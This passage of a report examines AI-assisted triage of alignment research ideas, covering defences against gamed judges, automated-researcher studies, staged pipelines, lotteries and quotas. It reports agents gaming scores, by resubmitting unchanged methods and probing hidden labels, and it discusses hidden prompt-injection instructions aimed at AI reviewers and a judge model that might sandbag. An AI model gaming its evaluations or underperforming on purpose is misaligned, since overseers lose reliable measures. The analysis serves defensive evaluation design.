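A laboratory that ranks only its own models' ideas doesn't face outside authors promoting their work. It also largely avoids hidden instructions, unless its generator copies them from a document it has read. But it still risks over-optimisation, because it controls both the generator and the judge and will want to use the judge to improve the generator. If both come from the same underlying model, they may also share preferences before the generator is trained on the judge's scores.

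### Which defences work

No single defence stops all three methods:

| Defence | Hidden instructions | Changes in presentation | Generator trained or filtered on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text that staff can also read | Stops most | No effect | No effect |
| One fixed format and style | Little effect | Reduces the gain | Little effect |
| Several judges, changed over time | Reduces the gain | Little effect | Reduces the gain |
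| Human checks kept out of training | Can detect | Can detect some | Can detect |
| Penalties for authors | Deter | Little effect | No effect |

**Plain text** protects against hidden instructions only if people can see everything the model reads. Extracting the text of a PDF isn't enough, because the extracted text can include the hidden text. It is safer to have applicants type their proposals into a plain form and to show staff exactly what the judge receives. For PDFs, *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, describes PhantomLint, a tool that looks for mismatches caused by hidden content and then checks that content for instructions.

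Putting every proposal in **a fixed format**, for example by rewriting them all in one style, can reduce the advantage bold authors have over modest ones. It can't correct false or exaggerated claims, even if it states them neutrally, so authors should have to give evidence for any improvement they expect. It also does little against a generator that has learned which topics or methods the judge overrates, because rewriting doesn't change a proposal's topic or methods.

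Using **several judges** helps when gaming works on only some of them. Suppose two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.5, about what Baumann and colleagues found among AI reviewers, and the 200 gamed ideas fool only one judge. Averaging the two scores reduces the number of gamed ideas in the top 100 from 55 to about 21. Ranking by the lower of the two scores reduces it to about eight, but also penalises good ideas that one judge scores low.

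Adding another judge model works best against hidden instructions, because models differ so much in how they respond to them. It would help less against rewriting, which raised scores from all three of Baumann's reviewer models. If an idea generator has been trained against judges, the funder should keep at least one judge out of that training and replace it from time to time. Even then, the new judge may share the errors that the generator has learned to exploit.

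Telling a judge to be stricter is a much weaker defence. In the study by Li, Wang and colleagues, strict instructions lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to presentation.

**Human checks** can detect any of the three methods, provided that the experts don't see the judge's scores and rate a random sample of ideas as well as the top ones. If the judge's average score rises from one batch to the next while the experts' average doesn't, the generator has probably learned to exploit the judge. The developer also has to keep the experts' ratings out of the generator's training, or the generator may learn to exploit the experts' weaknesses too. Presentation can fool people, as the early reviews of Si's ideas suggest. Carrying out a few of the ideas would be a firmer check, although agents can game experiment scores as well.

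**Penalties** suit hidden instructions because a conference can clearly define and ban them, although Keuper notes that some commentators justify the instructions as self-defence against reviewers who use models. Better presentation is much harder to penalise because ICML explicitly allows authors to use language models for writing, and there is no clear line between improving a paper's clarity and gaming its score.

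A generator has no reputation to lose, but its developer can limit how far training moves it from its original behaviour, as chatbot developers often do. The funder can also rely less on the very top of the ranking. In the worst case in the table, the top 1,000 ideas were worth more on average than the top 10, so the funder would do better to use the judge to produce a long shortlist and have people choose from it.

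## How a triage system for alignment ideas could be built and checked

A funder or laboratory with thousands of alignment ideas should first set aside the ones it can test directly. If an agent can run an experiment in an hour and get a meaningful score, nobody needs to predict the result. In two studies from 2026, researchers at Anthropic had agents search for alignment methods by running and scoring experiments.

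### Running ideas instead of ranking them

For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents tried to maximise the "performance gap recovered":

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{new method} - \text{weak model}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak model}}$$

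Each term is an accuracy on test questions, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and a new method scores 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

The task was to pick the better of two chat responses. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. They could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times, so luck may explain part of their lead.

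The agents did much better when each started from a different, deliberately vague research direction than they did in early trials, where the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The ideas in the pool clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled didn't work. Agents also kept using computing power on these ideas after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have redirected it. The team didn't repeat the early trials at full scale, but they are a reason to be cautious about generating thousands of ideas first and choosing among them later.

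In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader study in a paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and a blog post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents produced 1,601 methods to mitigate ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Each method used about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

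For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But the team also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The starting idea seems to matter little when an agent can quickly drop a bad one and try another.

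Ranking ideas before testing them saves money only if a test costs much more than a judgement. Suppose one idea in ten works, and a funder tests only the top tenth as ranked by the judge with 60% pairwise accuracy. About 22% of the tested ideas would work, so finding one success would take about 4.5 tests and 45 judgements, compared with ten tests if the funder chose ideas at random. In this example, ranking is cheaper only if a test costs more than about eight times as much as a judgement.

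The tests in the August study were so cheap that ranking the ideas first would have been pointless. Five agents working for up to 48 hours at $4 an hour produced about 150 scored methods, or about $6 each, plus perhaps a few dollars for the GPU. Stanford Impact Labs spent about $3 per proposal on its model comparisons, and at that price ranking saves money only when a test costs more than about $24. By contrast, the kind of project TASTE describes would have $120,000 for computing alone, enough to run a $10 test on each of the 10,000 ideas in the earlier example.

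### Where a measured score can mislead

The agents sometimes raised their scores without solving the problem. In the April study, one found that the most common answer to a maths problem was often correct, so it didn't need the weak model. Others worked out a few of the hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. In August, the team caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

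A method may also work only in the setting where the agents found it. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the best method from April had a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths but 0.47 on checking code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods, which originally had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't extract the model's preferences well enough, so the method may not be the problem.

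The August methods transferred better, at least to tests the agents hadn't seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model, but the scores covered only the ten failures the team measured.

A pass mark also needs checking, because a test can miss sizeable losses. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but with a few hundred questions per test, they could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, and on five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

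Some alignment failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and measuring them could take many long runs. For these failures, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* suggests training a model to predict which methods are worth testing in those runs. Ranking is most useful for this kind of work and for research whose results can't be scored reliably.

### The case that this work resists automation

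Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they also judge whether an experiment was informative and how to interpret it, but new data can correct them. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think about the arguments, and experts often disagree. Alignment research includes all three, and conceptual research is the hardest to automate because it is hard to tell whether the model did it well.

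Bowkis and colleagues add that alignment researchers may not get to learn from their mistakes. Physicists once widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. But if alignment researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, its developer may deploy it before anyone finds the error. The argument also applies to triage, because choosing research directions is one of the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe as hard to judge.

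They also worry about errors that many pieces of research share. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. A judge that prefers proposals based on familiar theories could fund a set of papers like this. And if developers train models on human approval, the training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

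The model that judges ideas might be misaligned. It could rank useful research low or hold back its best work, and it might still do well on tests whose answers people know. This is a reason to keep experiments and human decisions in the process, and not to let one model propose, judge and check the same ideas.

Carlsmith's main reply is to automate empirical research first, then use it to improve how people evaluate everything else. For example, automated researchers could test whether debates between models help people spot bad arguments. The models would only have to match the best human researchers, and work at that level should be easier to check than superhuman work. Other sciences also need better evaluation, so companies have commercial reasons to work on it. But he accepts that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, in which case the help with alignment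 could come too late.

The replies have weaknesses too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that normal science depends heavily on conceptual progress, which would make it harder to automate one without the other. In response to Bowkis and colleagues, another commenter described aircraft that flew into the ground while the autopilot did what its specification required. The engineers were checking the wrong property, and researchers from outside their field had to point this out.

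Bowkis and colleagues discuss training models on tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that the skill carries over to designing better tests. They warn that this training is only as good as the tests. They also suggest evaluating models on research projects that ended after the models' training cut-offs.

These arguments are stronger against letting models declare a system safe than against letting them sort proposals. A mistaken ranking usually wastes money, and people and experiments can still catch a bad idea that gets through. The greater danger is that a model keeps rejecting the same kind of good idea, because then nobody sees the results that would expose the mistake.

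### A staged system

A triage system could start with cheap checks and save expensive ones for the ideas that remain. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

| Stage | Ideas in | Ideas out | Information used | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 10,000 | 2,000 | Similarity of the texts, then a model's comparison | Merging ideas that differ in one crucial step |
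| Check feasibility | 2,000 | 1,200 | Budget, data, access to models, earlier work | Rejecting an idea that a small change would fix |
| Compare with models | 900 | 300 | Pairwise judgements within each research area | Favouring conventional ideas |
| Run pilot experiments | 300 | 60 | A small test with a pass mark set in advance | Running a test too small to show the effect |
| Human decision | 60 | 20 | The proposal and the pilot's results | Sharing a mistaken assumption |

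The comparison stage starts with 900 ideas because 300 of the 1,200 feasible ones have quick, trustworthy tests and go straight to agents.

Removing duplicates could greatly shrink the pool of ideas, as it did for Si's agent. The system should store the duplicates it removes, since one of them may contain a better experiment than the version it kept.

The feasibility check should ask factual questions, such as whether a dataset exists and whether the plan needs access to a commercial model's internal workings. If an answer rules out the plan, the proposer should get one chance to revise it. This would save ideas like the six in Si's study that called for human evaluation but worked with automatic scoring.

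Comparing each of the 900 ideas with 20 others would take 9,000 pairs, or 18,000 judgements if each pair is judged in both orders. The system keeps a third of the ideas because a stricter cut would lose too many good ones. If the judge is 60% accurate, even this cut would lose seven or eight of the best 20 ideas. At 55%, it would lose about ten.

Each pilot should be the cheapest experiment that could show the idea is wrong. With a limit of $1,000 each, 300 pilots would cost at most $300,000, compared with $2.4 million for the computing budgets of 20 projects like those in TASTE. Before a pilot starts, the system should fix the method's description and pass mark, as the August team did with its methods, so that nobody can reinterpret a failure as a success. For a conceptual idea, the pilot could be a short version of the argument that two experts try to refute.

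Experts should then read the last 60 proposals without the models' scores and record their own choices before seeing the ranking. At an hour per proposal, this would take each expert about a week and a half. The defences against gaming described earlier apply throughout.

### Measuring what the system misses

A funder normally learns how its chosen projects turn out but not what the rejected ones would have achieved. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, explains that most studies of grant scores are hard to interpret because they cover only funded projects. The "la Caixa" Foundation had the same problem once it began acting on its models' recommendations.

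In one past exception, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act briefly relaxed the funding cut-off at the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which funded 165 grants that it would normally have rejected. Their citation impact per million dollars was not clearly different from that of 458 grants above the cut-off. Wang notes that this doesn't prove the two groups were equally good. Funders also don't choose such grants at random, so the results may not apply to other rejected applications.

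A random sample would avoid that problem. Suppose the illustrative system gives 230 of its 300 pilot places to the top-ranked ideas, 30 to ideas drawn by lottery from those near the cut-off, 10 to ideas that divide the judges, and 30 to a random sample of the remaining 630 ideas. If three of those last 30 pass their pilots, the system is probably missing about 63 ideas that would pass, though the 95% range is wide, from about 13 to 167. The people who run the pilots shouldn't know which ideas came from the random sample, or they may put less effort into them.

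Such a small sample is much worse for finding rare, outstanding ideas. If one rejected idea in a hundred is outstanding, a sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing none. The funder would have to combine results from several rounds. It would also have to fund a few of the successful ideas as full projects, because a promising pilot can still lead to a disappointing project.

Before each pilot starts, the judge should also record a probability that the idea will pass. The Brier score is a simple way to score these forecasts. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the pilot passes and 0.49 if it fails. If 20% of pilots pass, a judge that always forecasts 20% scores 0.16 on average, so a useful judge has to score lower than 0.16.

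Finding out whether the judge does better than guessing may take several rounds. Distinguishing 60% pairwise accuracy from guessing takes about 200 independent pairs. If 60 of 300 pilots pass, the funder can form at most 60 pairs of one pass and one failure without using any idea twice. Numerical results, instead of pass or fail, would provide more pairs and more information. Without the random sample, the test would include only ideas that the judge had already rated highly.

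### Lotteries near the cut-off

Funders in New Zealand, Switzerland, Britain and elsewhere already use partial lotteries, in which reviewers first assess the applications and chance decides among some of them (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, 2026). One reason is that scores near the cut-off depend heavily on who reviews an application. In an Australian study that Wang describes, 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded with different reviewers. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) cites an estimate that detecting small differences reliably would take 100 or more reviewers per proposal.

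The British Academy has tested a lottery for small research grants since 2022. About 60% of applications pass a quality check and enter the draw. Applications rose by about 70%, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. The trial shows that a lottery can change who applies and who wins, but not whether it funds better research. The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the research turned out.

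Drawing at random from everything above a threshold can fund a proposal while rejecting a clearly stronger one, as *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. Limiting the lottery to applications near the cut-off reduces this problem, but a small change in one score can still move an application into or out of the draw. Using real review data, Goldberg and colleagues found that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3.

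They propose making the chance rise gradually with the score:

$$p_i = \min(1, \max(0, w u_i + b))$$

Here u is an idea's score, w sets how steeply its chance of getting a place rises with that score, and b makes all the chances add up to the number of places. Suppose four ideas with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 compete for two places. With w = 2, b is −0.6 and their chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. If the second idea's score rises to 0.5, b becomes −0.7, so its chance rises only to 30% and the third idea's falls to 70%.

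When the judge is weak, a lottery near the cut-off sacrifices little quality. In the illustrative system, the 30 lottery places could go to ideas drawn at random from the 90 ranked just below the top 230. With a 60% judge, the first of these 90 would be only about 0.09 standard deviations better than the last, on average. Because chance would decide which of them got a pilot, the pilots would also show how ideas in this range perform. A lottery also lets human panels stop debating nearly equal proposals.

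### Ideas that divide the judges

Some funders let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one programme such a vote since 2017. The vote is meant to save unusual ideas that one expert has good reason to support but that averaged scores would reject.

Wang tested this reasoning on 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected. He ranked them by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, adjusted for the average score and the number of reviewers. When the rule could rescue a tenth as many papers as the conference had accepted, it did about as well as a lottery, to within five percentile points of later citations. Choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores did 7.75 points better than Wang's rule (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09).

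These results don't settle whether such votes work. Citations are a poor measure of alignment research, and Wang could verify them for only 69.8% of the papers. The reviewers also weren't using a scarce vote, and someone who can rescue only one proposal may choose it more carefully than someone who gives a high score. Still, the study is a good reason to begin with only a few reserved places, such as the ten in the illustrative system, and to compare their results with those from the lottery.

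When the judges are models, the system should first check whether a disagreement is just an order effect or random variation. If it is neither, an expert can look for the reason. If one model detected a flaw that the others missed, the idea shouldn't get a reserved place.

### Separate quotas by research area

The system could give each research area its own share of places and rank ideas only within that area. People would then decide how important each area is, and the judge wouldn't have to compare, say, a test for deception with a mathematical theory of agents.

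Quotas also protect against shared mistakes. If all 20 funded projects depend on one assumption with a 60% chance of being true, there is at least a 40% chance that they all fail. If they instead form four groups that depend on four unrelated assumptions, each with the same 60% chance, the risk that all four assumptions are false is under 3%. Areas with different names can still share an assumption, so somebody has to check which assumptions the projects share.

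The Anthropic studies had mixed results on whether variety helps. In the April study, agents did much better when given different directions. In the August study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, but groups of agents that explored more widely didn't score higher. Giving five agents different human ideas didn't help either. When the team accepted only methods that a model judged novel, the winning method did much better on power seeking in a separate audit, but worse on sycophancy. Quotas are therefore useful mainly because they reduce the risk of a shared failure, and they may lower average quality somewhat if one area has much better ideas than another.

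### A small working prototype

The Unjournal, which commissions independent evaluations of research papers, has built a simple system of this kind. The system, described in the post *Unjournal AI-assisted research prioritization dashboard (very early prototype)*, collects recent papers from sources such as NBER, SSRN and the economics section of arXiv. Models from the GPT-5.4 family score each paper on its relevance to decisions, its prominence, the value of evaluating it now and the potential of its methods. The scores estimate the value of commissioning an evaluation, not the quality of the research.

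The models receive only abstracts and basic publication details. The developers say that the recommendations are not yet well calibrated and that many are mediocre. They use the recommendations alongside human choices. The dashboard is public, and the developers invite comments on it.

The prototype does a much easier job than triage for alignment ideas, because the papers already exist and a bad recommendation wastes at most one evaluation, so it is also a good place to try the checks described here. The Unjournal could randomly choose a few papers with low scores, record the models' predictions, commission evaluations and count how many valuable papers the models would have missed.
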